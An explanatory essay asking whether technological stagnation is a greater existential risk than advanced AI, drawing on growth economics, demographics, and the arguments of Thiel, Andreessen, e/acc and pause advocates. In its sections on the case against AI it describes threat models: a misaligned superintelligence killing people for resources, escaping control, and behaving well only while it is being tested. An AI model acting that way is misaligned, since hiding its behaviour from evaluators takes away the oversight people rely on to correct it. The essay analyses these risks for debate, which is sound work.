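# Is technological stagnation a greater existential risk than advanced AI?

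## What stagnation means and how strong the evidence for it is

Technological stagnation is a lasting slowdown or end of innovation. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, human extinction, or a collapse or oppressive order from which humanity never recovers. Some investors, economists and writers, including the investor Peter Thiel, argue that slowing AI endangers humanity more than AI does, because a world with few new ideas and a shrinking population may decline or fall under permanent centralised control. Others argue that advanced AI could kill or disempower everyone, and that no plausible delay would do as much harm.

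People on both sides often conflate a delay of a few years to the most capable AI systems, a permanent halt to AI, and a general end to technological progress. Most of the economic research on stagnation concerns the last of these. Economists study whether research still yields as much growth as it used to, and what happens to growth when there are fewer people to do it.

### When stagnation would be a catastrophe

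In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but Ord also includes an irreversible collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. People can therefore survive an existential catastrophe, provided the loss of potential is permanent.

Permanent stagnation can meet that condition. If technology stopped near its present level forever, humanity might live for another hundred thousand years, about as well off as today, until an asteroid or a supervolcano killed everyone. A more capable civilisation might have deflected the asteroid, and might have settled other worlds long before. Humanity would have missed nearly everything it could have become, even though no generation before the last suffered a disaster.

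A century of slow growth would not in itself be an existential catastrophe. The Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, so a hundred-year delay would use up less than a millionth of the time available, and growth can pick up again afterwards. Slow growth might still cause a war or a tyranny that never ended, but the war or tyranny would then be the catastrophe, and anyone making this argument would need evidence that slow growth leads to such outcomes.

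A good objection to classing both stagnation and extinction as existential risks is that the shared label makes a claim that depends on contested ethics seem as widely accepted as the horror of extinction. Extinction means the death of more than eight billion people, which is terrible on almost any moral view. Permanent stagnation at today's living standards kills nobody by itself. The loss is mainly of future lives, and better lives, that never come about. Ranking that loss with extinction requires accepting the impersonal view, on which the lives of possible future people count as well, and usually also that a world with more good lives is a better world. On the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now, stagnation deprives them of medicines and wealth they would otherwise have had, which is serious but much less bad than everyone's death.

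"Stagnation" can mean slower growth, a lasting plateau or decline. Slower growth is the mildest. After two centuries, an economy growing at 2% a year is about 52 times its original size and one growing at 1% is only about 7 times, but the slower economy still reaches 52 times roughly two centuries later. A lasting plateau is worse because output approaches a ceiling and stays there. In a decline, people lose abilities they once had. Writers on the subject usually mean slower growth. The essay *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, for instance, equates stagnation with the slower growth of the last fifty years or so. Only a plateau or a decline could be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, and only if it were permanent.

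### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, so it measures research productivity by dividing growth by the number of researchers. For the whole US economy, growth here means growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that additional labour and capital do not account for. The number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker, which gives the number of researchers that the spending could have paid for.

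By this measure, US research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed somewhat. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, or more than 5% a year. Computer chips are a cleaner example because the number of transistors on a chip doubled steadily for decades, about every two years. Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the end of the period as in the early 1970s.

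The figures imply that steady growth needs ever more research effort, not that growth has to stop. Chips, for example, kept improving because the industry kept hiring. But some of the ways rich countries have supplied that effort are hard to repeat, since a country can lengthen schooling or move more of its workforce into research only up to a point. An accounting exercise highlighted in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* (For Our Posterity) attributes about 1.7 percentage points of the 2% annual US growth since the 1950s to temporary changes like these.

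In the most thorough challenge, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) point out that Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth instead of observing them directly. This works only if ideas turn into growth at a constant rate and nothing else interferes. Fort and colleagues linked US Census records on private employers to patents from 1977 onwards, so that they could study how research leads to ideas separately from how ideas lead to growth.

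Neither step has weakened in their data. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10% more on research went on to gain about 2.6% more patents, and by the 2010s about 4.8% more. A rise of 10 percentage points in the growth of a firm's patent stock went with 1.2 points of extra growth in sales per worker at the start of the period and 3.7 points at the end. However, the growth not explained by a firm's patents, size and age fell from the early 1990s, so something was holding back firms in general.

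The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* lists possible bottlenecks: new methods spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest, a slower-growing workforce founds fewer companies, and large incumbents use political connections to keep out rivals. Goldschlag works at the group, so the essay is not an independent endorsement. The magazine Asterisk similarly suggests that ideas may only have become harder to sell.

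This overturns the earlier result less than the title suggests. Patents are only some of the ideas that matter, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and their estimates show an association without establishing cause.

The two teams also count different things. Suppose a laboratory always makes ten inventions a year for every million dollars it spends. Fort and colleagues would record steady inventions per dollar. Bloom and colleagues count the percentage added to the existing stock of inventions, and ten inventions add 1% to a stock of a thousand but only 0.1% to a stock of ten thousand, so the two teams can both be right. Neither team disputes the overall pattern in the Census data, where research inputs tripled and growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. They disagree about the cause, and so about whether better policy could lift growth without a larger supply of researchers.

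### A shrinking population

If growth does need ever more researchers, future population size matters. The United Nations expects the world's population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100 (*UN projects world population to peak within this century*, 2024). *World Population Prospects 2024* (United Nations, 2024) puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from an estimate of about 30% a decade earlier. *Global population growth is slowing* (Buchholz, 2026) still used the UN figures in July 2026, with 2084 as the peak year.

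The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the world's population to peak much sooner, in 2056 (Aris, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, 2026), at only 9.0 billion people (红星新闻, *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年*, 2026). In their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they judge that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, the number of births per woman that keeps a population constant. The population will keep growing for some decades because so many people are still young. They also find that fertility is trending down in 219 countries and territories and levelling off in none.

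Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what a falling population would do to innovation. Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, starts from a simple rule. Let A be the stock of knowledge and N the number of researchers. Knowledge grows at the rate aN/A^b, where a is a constant and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Now let N shrink at a steady rate n, and call today's growth rate of knowledge g. Adding up all the growth from now to time t gives

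(A / A today)^b = 1 + (b·g/n) · (1 − e^(−nt)).

As t increases, the last term approaches 1, and knowledge approaches a ceiling of (1 + b·g/n)^(1/b) times its present level.

Suppose g and n are both 1%, and b is 3, which is close to Bloom and colleagues' estimate. The ceiling is then the cube root of 4, or about 1.59, so knowledge rises by about 59% in total and then stops.

| Years from now | Researchers, compared with today | Knowledge, compared with today | Yearly growth of knowledge |
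|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00% |
| 50 | 61% | 1.30 | 0.28% |
| 100 | 37% | 1.43 | 0.13% |
| 200 | 14% | 1.53 | 0.04% |
| Limit | 0% | 1.59 | 0% |

The reason is easy to see. A workforce that shrinks by 1% a year will do, in all the time to come, only as much research as today's workforce would do in a hundred years. A population that held steady would also reach 1.59 after a century, and would then carry on, ever more slowly but without a ceiling. Half of the total gain arrives within about 49 years. (Jones prints half-lives of 85 to 133 years, but those follow from his formula when the population shrinks by 0.5% a year.)

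In this model, growth slows if the population is constant, and living standards plateau if it shrinks. Jones notes that living standards fall if people also forget things at a constant rate, and he cites Michael Kremer's example of Tasmania, whose inhabitants lost technologies over thousands of years. Kremer himself thought such cases were of limited importance for the world as a whole.

Jones adds a version in which families choose how many children to have. Families overlook the benefit that their children's ideas bring to everyone else, so they have too few, and subsidies can correct this. But if a government waits until productivity growth has dropped below about 0.1% a year, the best policy in the model switches to letting the population dwindle, because an extra person's ideas now add so little to what is already known. This result concerns what an ideal planner would choose. It does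 not show that a later generation would be unable to recover, which the definition of an existential catastrophe requires.

Jones says that the paper is not a forecast, and stagnation might be avoided in several ways. Groups with high fertility might come to make up more of the population. The world could also make use of talent it has been wasting. For Our Posterity quotes Jones on the "new Einsteins" whom poverty in China and India, and barriers against women, have kept out of research. More researchers would help, but under the formula, if their number quadrupled at once and then shrank by 1% a year, knowledge would still stop growing, after rising by 135% instead of the 59% expected without the increase.

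Other economists doubt that the plateau follows. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) includes a case in which technological progress makes up for demographic decline, although under the model's conventional assumptions faster population growth still raises productivity growth. Robin Hanson argues instead that a shrinking economy cannot count on innovation to rescue it, in Overcoming Bias' *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*. Nobody can yet test these views on a world whose population has fallen for generations.

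### Whether AI can replace the missing researchers

AI is the most important way to avoid stagnation for this question. Nothing in Jones's formula requires N to be human, and he names AI as something that could keep living standards rising while the population falls.

AI's results in 2026 make this more than theoretical. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). One engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days, according to Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026).

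The economy as a whole shows no such leap. Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the previous two years. One year's figure is weak evidence either way, because output per hour also moves with investment and the business cycle, and a proof in pure mathematics does not raise it. Still, anyone who expects AI to end stagnation soon has to explain why productivity growth has not picked up.

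In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as proofs and much programming, and its performance on open-ended tasks, which make up a good deal of research.

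The dispute over ideas also affects whether AI could cure stagnation. If Bloom and colleagues are right, a shortage of research effort limits growth, and millions of artificial researchers are the obvious remedy. If Fort and colleagues are right, stagnation looks less inevitable, but AI also looks less like a cure. The Economic Innovation Group argues that a large increase in new ideas may do little for growth while other things hold firms back, though it allows that AI could still help by making goods and services cheaper.

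Laboratories and equipment may be a further limit. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2022) estimated from US data for 1968 to 2019 that research equipment and research workers are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8. When the elasticity is below 1, adding workers without adding equipment can raise research output only up to a limit. If that holds for artificial workers, a shortage of instruments would soon limit what a million AI chemists could do, unless AI also made instruments cheaper to build.

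In Jones's formula with b = 3, keeping knowledge growing at 1% a year requires research effort to grow by 3% a year, or about twentyfold in a century. If the human research workforce shrank by 1% a year over that century, AI would have to do about 98% of the work by the end of it.

AI that could do that would also be the kind people fear. It would have to plan long projects, carry them out with little supervision and, since AI is itself a field of research, design its own successors. Misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, is most dangerous in systems with those abilities. Narrower tools, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins, carry less of this risk. But if a tool made each researcher four times as productive, the effect in the formula would be the same as having four times as many researchers. A shrinking population would still lead to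 a plateau, though a higher one.

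## The case that stagnation is the greater danger

### Stagnation and world government

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, is the best-known defender of the view that stagnation threatens humanity more than AI does. He has argued for it in interviews and, since 2025, in lectures on the Antichrist, the false saviour of Christian prophecy. Thiel uses the word for any person, ideology or system that seeks to rule the whole world, so most of his argument doesn't depend on the theology.

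Thiel starts from the claim that progress outside computing has slowed since about 1970. The Nation (2025) found the same worry throughout his long interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times that June. *EA as Antichrist*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that reconstructs his position premise by premise, quotes his example of travel. Travel got faster for centuries, first with ships, then railways, then aircraft, until airlines retired Concorde in 2003.

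Thiel then argues that without growth, one group can gain only at another's expense. He told the Hoover Institution in October 2024 that zero growth would produce a "zero sum nasty Malthusian society", more autocratic and more totalitarian than today's. He therefore thinks doing without dangerous technologies is more dangerous than having them. He sees AI as the main source of growth left, and told Douthat that without it "there's just nothing going on". In The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), he lists several things he dislikes about AI but says that if society has no other source of growth, "we would be out of our minds not to take it".

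The last part of Thiel's argument is that people would never accept a world government for its own sake, but might accept one out of fear of annihilation. He cites the early atomic-age slogan "one world or none" and *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on technologies so destructive that only effective global governance could contain them. Thiel reasons that a government would have to monitor every keystroke to stop everyone everywhere from building a forbidden AI. Nobody could leave such a state and no rival could outgrow it, so stagnation would become permanent, and therefore an existential catastrophe.

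Thiel discussed AI much more in one of his two main statements of 2026 than in the other. *The Pope and the Antichrist*, which he wrote with Sam Wolfe for First Things, is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI's belief that he was living in the end times. It warns of a totalitarian "peace and safety", but it mentions AI only once, in a list of dangers that also includes demographic collapse, and does not discuss regulating it. His autumn lectures in Nashville addressed regulation directly. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026), which draws on recordings obtained by Politico, reports that Thiel presents AI regulation as a path to centralised control. He also said that effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and funds much AI safety research, had "brainwashed" many people in the field. *Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise* (VisuNews,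 2026) gives a hostile account of the 12 October lecture, in which Thiel said that the atomic bomb had turned public faith in science into fear, and that the managers who took charge of that fear had brought stagnation. He placed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI, in the same tradition.

The link between low growth and tyranny has some support, but recent history supports it less than Thiel suggests. Japan has grown slowly since the early 1990s, and Italy's output per person was about the same in 2019 as in 2000, yet both are still democracies. *Going to Extremes* (2016), by Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch, found that far-right parties increased their vote share by about 30% after financial crises, but found no such effect after ordinary recessions. This suggests that sudden crashes help the far right more than slow growth does. Thiel himself told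 The Spectator that ageing countries lack the young people who drove fascism and communism, and that any revival would be "very low-energy". However, the evidence from Japan and Italy covers only a few decades in rich countries while the world around them grew, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if growth stopped everywhere for centuries.

AI might also not produce the kind of growth the argument depends on. Thiel expects a few companies to capture much of the return, and thinks AI will replace workers more than it helps them, so that it "will have a zero sum feel to a lot of people". If so, growth from AI could increase the resentment that growth is supposed to prevent.

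The step from regulation to world government is weaker still. When Peter Robinson interviewed Thiel for the Hoover Institution, he raised the idea that a large government could leave most decisions to the smallest unit able to make them. Thiel replied that anything as absolute as the control of nuclear weapons would have to be decided at the top. But governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons for more than fifty years through a treaty, export controls and inspectors, and no world state has followed. North Korea gives Thiel's argument some support, since it left the treaty in 2003 and built a bomb. An agreement that leaves countries independent may be too loose to stop one that is determined to build nuclear weapons.

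Whether controlling AI would require mass surveillance depends largely on how many sites inspectors would have to watch. As long as the most capable models need huge data centres full of specialised chips, a treaty could cover those sites without monitoring everyone's computer use. If better methods let a small group train a dangerous model on ordinary hardware, the surveillance state Thiel warns of becomes a more realistic worry.

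Thiel has another answer that doesn't require a world state. He told Douthat that the US drug and nuclear regulators already govern much of the world because other countries defer to them, and that nobody could simply design a modular reactor and build it in Argentina. But in 2014 Argentina began building CAREM, a small reactor of its own design, under its own regulator, though the project later stalled, largely over money. China is building dozens of reactors. Deference does spread caution between countries, but a country can stop deferring, so this is a poor model for inescapable stagnation.

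Critics also point out that the argument suits Thiel's investments. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, notes that Palantir benefits from light oversight and that Thiel's Antichrist resembles the people who want to regulate him. Lichtenberg adds that nobody can discuss a regulation on its merits with someone who regards its supporters as the Antichrist's helpers. The charge of self-interest is a reason to check Thiel's evidence carefully, but it does not show that he is wrong, and he was writing about stagnation long before the current AI boom. It is odder that Thiel warns about a surveillance state when he co-founded Palantir, which sells surveillance and data-analysis software to governments.

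The most serious difficulty is that Thiel does not expect very much from AI. He told Douthat that it was "roughly on the scale of the internet in the late ’90s" and that he was not sure it would end the stagnation. If that is right, by slowing AI the world would lose something like another internet boom, which is a large loss but hardly a threat to humanity's future. If AI is powerful enough to end stagnation, he can't dismiss its dangers, including tyranny, so easily. *EA as Antichrist* suggests that Thiel worries little about AI in the hands of dictators because he does not expect it to be that powerful.

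Thiel ranks world government as a greater danger than catastrophe because almost nobody worries about it. Neglect is a good reason to give a risk more attention, but it isn't evidence that the risk is larger.

### Lives lost to delay

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023) that intelligence lies behind nearly everything that has improved human life, and that AI will give everyone more of it. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023) adds that growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology, but that only technology can sustain it because populations are shrinking and resources are limited. Andreessen also argues in the manifesto that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, so any slowdown will cost lives. He calls deaths that a blocked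 AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

The claim about deaths is plausible, whether or not "murder" is the right word for them. About 62 million people die each year. If AI will one day prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean about 6 million more deaths, which is more than most wars have caused.

But extinction would kill about 8.2 billion. On these figures, a one-year delay would prevent more deaths than it caused among people now alive if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.08 percentage points, or one in 1,300. Someone who thinks a delay would not reduce the risk should still oppose it, and Bostrom's calculation of the harm from delay is much more careful. This comparison shows only that a large number of preventable deaths does not settle whether to delay. It also assumes that the slowdown would hold back the AI that would have saved people.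 A rule that applied only to the most capable general systems might not affect drug-design programs, although progress in general AI may well speed up medicine too.

So Andreessen needs a separate argument that AI will not kill everyone, and *Why AI Will Save the World* offers one. It calls the fear a category error because AI is mathematics and code, is not alive, and did not evolve a drive to survive or fight. The essay also complains that people who predict doom offer no testable hypothesis, which is a fair criticism of vague predictions. The point about life is less convincing, because a system can pursue a goal effectively without being alive or wanting anything in the human sense, as a chess program does when it beats a person. The danger depends on which goals an AI system pursues and how capable it is, and Andreessen's argument does not settle either.

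His essay ends with a different danger, that China will win the race for AI and spread its authoritarian use of the technology. This is an argument against the United States slowing down alone, but a much weaker one against a slowdown that China joins.

### The thermodynamic argument

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants AI and other technology developed as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the chip company Extropic, co-founded it under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. The movement's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) bases the case for growth on physics. It describes life as a process by which matter gets better at capturing useful energy and turning it into waste heat, and claims that the universe favours futures in which larger and smarter civilisations do this on an ever greater scale. It advises people to work with this tendency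 instead of fighting it.

The physics behind this is real. For a small system in contact with surroundings at temperature T, the probabilities of a process and of its exact reverse are related by

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT),

where Q is the heat that the forward process releases and k is Boltzmann's constant. Each extra unit of heat of size kT makes the reverse about 2.7 times less likely in comparison. A process that gives off a great deal of heat is thus very hard to undo. The physicist Jeremy England built on results of this kind to suggest that matter with a steady outside source of energy may tend to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing and dissipating it. Verdon extends the idea to companies and civilisations.

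The formula does not support that extension, because it compares a process with its own reverse and does not rank different possible futures. A civilisation is also not especially good at producing waste heat. The Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and re-emits it as heat whether or not anyone lives here, while humanity uses about 20 terawatts. A lifeless planet with a darker surface would absorb more sunlight and so emit more heat.

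Even if physics did favour growth, it would not follow that people should want it. Physics also favours the decay of the human body, which accelerationists hope medicine will resist. Nobody needs to campaign for growth if it is inevitable, and if people can choose it, they need a reason other than physics, such as the good it does for people. An AI that killed everyone and then harnessed the energy of a thousand stars would do very well by the thermodynamic standard. The *Notes* partly accept this, since they profess no particular loyalty to biological life.

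A version of the argument based on competition is more persuasive. Groups that grow tend to displace groups that do not, so anyone who wants their values to last should attach them to something that grows. This version doesn't depend on a cosmic purpose, but it does assume that rivals keep growing, which makes it another argument against slowing down unilaterally.

Verdon also claims that central control makes civilisation fragile. If one authority decides how everyone develops AI, its mistakes affect everyone, and nobody has tried another approach that others could learn from. Engineers build backups into important systems for the same reason.

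Whether this applies to AI depends on whether one failure is enough to destroy everyone. Suppose each laboratory has an independent 5% chance of making a disastrous mistake. If civilisation falls only when every laboratory fails, having ten laboratories instead of one cuts the risk from 5% to about one in ten trillion. But if a single mistake is enough, having ten raises the risk to about 40%. Tyranny looks more like the first case, since free countries can hold out against a dictator elsewhere. An uncontrolled superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, might need to escape only once. Accelerationists would answer that other AI systems could contain it, and if so, the 40% is much too high.

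### Growth, doom and declining populations

The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) that societies should aim for the highest sustainable growth that respects human rights, because growth compounds over generations. In a March 2023 blog post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, he favors going ahead with AI. He says that nobody can foresee the effects of such a large change, so any particular story of doom is only one remote possibility among many. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that being unsure what will happen is no reason to think it will be fine. Cowen's standard also leaves room for caution, because growth that ends in extinction is not sustainable.

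Robin Hanson regards falling fertility as the clearest example of what he calls cultural drift. Cultures once varied widely, and famine, war and competition removed those that served their members badly. Hanson argues in *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) that the world has since merged into something close to one culture, which changes quickly under little such pressure, so harmful habits can spread everywhere. He expects small, insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, to eventually replace the present civilisation. That would interrupt innovation for a long time and perhaps destroy much that people now value, but people would survive, and their descendants might start innovating again.

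Elon Musk fears both population collapse and advanced AI. He has called population collapse a much bigger risk to civilisation than global warming, and he signed the March 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He has also founded an AI company. In September 2026 he backed a call by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). These views are compatible because populations shrink over generations, and delaying AI by a few years would do little to make that problem worse.

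### The nuclear power analogy

People who fear stagnation often point to nuclear power. Thiel told The Spectator that society reacted late to nuclear weapons, in the 1970s, and turned against science in general. Reactors could have supplied electricity without carbon emissions, but people feared that they would help countries make bombs. Such caution can lead to many deaths, because the usual alternative was to burn coal and gas. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, 2013) estimates that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by 2009. More reactors would have prevented more deaths, although high building costs, as well as fear, limited their construction.

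The analogy works against people who count only the harm a technology does and ignore the harm done without it, but it fails for the worst case. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 killed about 30 people within months, and estimates of the eventual cancer deaths run from thousands to tens of thousands. The harm was still limited, and engineers learned from it. If a superintelligence escaped human control and killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

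Governments could also treat nuclear reactors and bombs differently, because a reactor cannot explode like a bomb and inspectors can track its fuel. But an AI model that designs medicines may also be able to design a pathogen, so regulators who wanted to be lenient with the first use and strict with the second would often be dealing with the same system.

### The Trump administration

People close to Thiel brought the fear of stagnation into the US government. Lichtenberg recounts that Thiel bankrolled JD Vance's Senate campaign. In February 2025 Vance, by then vice-president, told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and suggested that large companies ask for safety rules partly to keep out competitors. The United States then declined to sign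 the summit's declaration.

Sixteen months later the same administration was deciding which models Americans could use. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

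Thiel could reasonably see some of what he fears in this, since officials acted quickly and secretly, citing safety. But the controls came from one national government that distrusts international bodies and wants its own companies to win. And when it made Anthropic withdraw its models, they were available again within three weeks.

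## The case that advanced AI is the greater danger

People who fear advanced AI more than stagnation usually claim that a superintelligence may well be misaligned, that a misaligned one could cause a total and final loss, that people can reverse a slowdown in AI if it proves to be a mistake, and that they can slow AI while the rest of technology advances. The argument is much weaker if any of these claims is badly wrong, and each has a serious reply.

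### Whether a superintelligence would be misaligned

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make this case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train an AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals directly, and nobody can yet reliably read the resulting goals from the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected humans for having children but did not stop them from inventing contraception. They expect a superintelligence to end up with a goal its developers did not intend, and to kill people because it could use the resources they depend on for something else.

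Dario Amodei objects in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that this reasoning rests on a hidden assumption that an AI system must pursue one narrow goal single-mindedly. Commenters on the forum LessWrong replied, under *On the Adolescence of Technology*, that single-mindedness is a conclusion people have argued for carefully. Today's models mostly behave as Amodei describes, with many competing tendencies, but that is limited evidence about far more capable systems. The comparison with evolution is also limited, because developers can inspect and retrain their models, which evolution could not do with its products. The comparison supports a real chance of misalignment better than the near-certainty in the book's title. But the rest of the argument doesn't need certainty, just as a 5% chance of a crash would be enough to keep most people off an aircraft.

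### Whether the loss would be total and final

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published *My Techno-Optimism* in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He shares much of the manifesto's enthusiasm for technology, but argues that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that companies seeking profit won't find the best direction by themselves. He singles out AI because most disasters leave survivors who can rebuild, whereas a superintelligence that turned against people might leave none, even on Mars.

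The hope that smaller failures will come first and teach everyone to be careful, as they have in aviation, depends on weak systems failing in ways that resemble the failures of strong ones. A system that could tell when its developers were testing it might behave well until they could no longer stop it.

Robin Hanson's more radical reply is that future AI systems would be humanity's descendants, so the world might still have a great future if they replaced people. This reply matters mainly on the impersonal view, because on the person-affecting view the death of everyone alive is just as bad whatever replaces them. Even on the impersonal view, the value of that future depends on whether the AI systems would be conscious and value anything worthwhile, which nobody knows. If they were not conscious and pursued an arbitrary goal, a planet full of them might be worth no more than an empty one.

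### Whether people could reverse a slowdown

In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. After a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, most of the work resumed under safety rules, and a large biotechnology industry followed. But restrictions can also last for decades after the technology has changed. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, and no president ordered its repeal until June 2025.

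Half a century is still very short compared with the permanent stagnation that would count as an existential catastrophe. Suppose each generation has a one in twenty chance of lifting a ban on advanced AI. The ban then has a 13% chance of surviving forty generations, or about a thousand years, and less than a 2% chance of surviving two thousand years. Thiel would reply that these chances are not independent, because a world government strong enough to impose the ban could also prevent anyone from lifting it.

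Yudkowsky and Soares's proposals give that reply some force. They call for international monitoring of any cluster with more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, and for governments to be prepared to bomb data centres that break the rules. Eight chips fit in a single server, so inspectors would have to watch far more than a few giant sites. But they could do much of this by tracking chip sales, without reading anyone's keystrokes.

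### Whether other technology could advance without it

Pause advocates answer the charge that they would cause stagnation mainly by saying they want to stop very little. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general systems until developers can build them safely, and would leave most existing uses of AI alone. In a 2023 essay for Time, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky considered an exception for systems trained solely on problems in biology, provided they never learned to talk or plan, but said he would drop it at once if it made a ban harder to agree on. He and Soares also favour research into making people more intelligent, so that they might eventually solve the alignment problem.

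These answers work well for a pause of a few years, but less well for a halt that lasts until someone solves alignment, which could take a very long time. In Jones's model, narrow tools and cleverer researchers would raise the plateau that a shrinking population eventually reaches, but not remove it. An advocate of a long halt therefore has to hope that the population stops shrinking or that the halt ends before the shrinkage matters much.

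The essay *Safe Stasis Fallacy* criticizes some effective altruists for assuming that society would stand still if technology did. Holding back nuclear power, for example, led to more use of coal. Similarly, if AI stopped improving today, companies would still use existing models to automate jobs and people would still use them to spread disinformation, without the productivity gains that might have paid for a remedy. The essay concludes that both halting and continuing AI development carry risks, and that someone can accept this argument and still want to shut AI down.

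Some longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, go further and hold that never building advanced AI would be an existential catastrophe. They doubt that humans could settle other star systems or protect themselves from every natural disaster without advanced AI. If they are right, humanity would lose nearly as much of its potential by renouncing it as by dying out. Bostrom, whose work on superintelligence did much to spread fear of it, told the magazine UnHerd in 2023 that never developing it would be tragic.

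This is a good argument against a permanent ban but a poor one against waiting, since even a century is a tiny part of the time available. It also assumes that humans could never find another route to the same future, even with a hundred thousand years to look. Anyone who uses it to oppose a pause has to show that the pause would probably become permanent.

### The debate between Connor Leahy and Guillaume Verdon

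Connor Leahy, then head of the AI safety company Conjecture, debated Verdon for about three hours on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. According to MLStreetTalk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), they first discussed whether society should ban any technology, then moved on to leaded petrol, a hypothetical way to destroy the universe, and how much risk is tolerable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy* (2024) that Leahy spent much of the first two hours questioning Verdon about his position.

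Leaded petrol is evidence against relying on markets to remove harmful technology. Companies began selling it in 1923, and refinery workers died of lead poisoning the next year. Drivers had little reason to stop buying it, because it made their engines run more smoothly and the lead also harmed children who had bought nothing. Regulators were also slow. The United States banned it for road vehicles only in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The world survived such a long delay because leaded petrol was never going to kill everyone.

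Physicists think empty space might not be in its most stable state, and that a change to a more stable one would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Suppose a scientist found a way to trigger this change with ordinary equipment and published it. One malicious or careless person in eight billion would be enough to end the universe. Competition could not contain the damage, and nobody would survive to learn from the mistake. So anyone who thinks the scientist should keep the method secret accepts that people should suppress some knowledge. They can still deny that AI is similar, since AI has enormous benefits and people can use it for defence.

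The two sides should be able to negotiate over how much risk to accept. Avoiding all risk of catastrophe would require forbidding almost all research, while accepting any level of risk would mean letting scientists publish regardless of the danger. Anyone who rejects both extremes needs to set a threshold and judge whether AI exceeds it.

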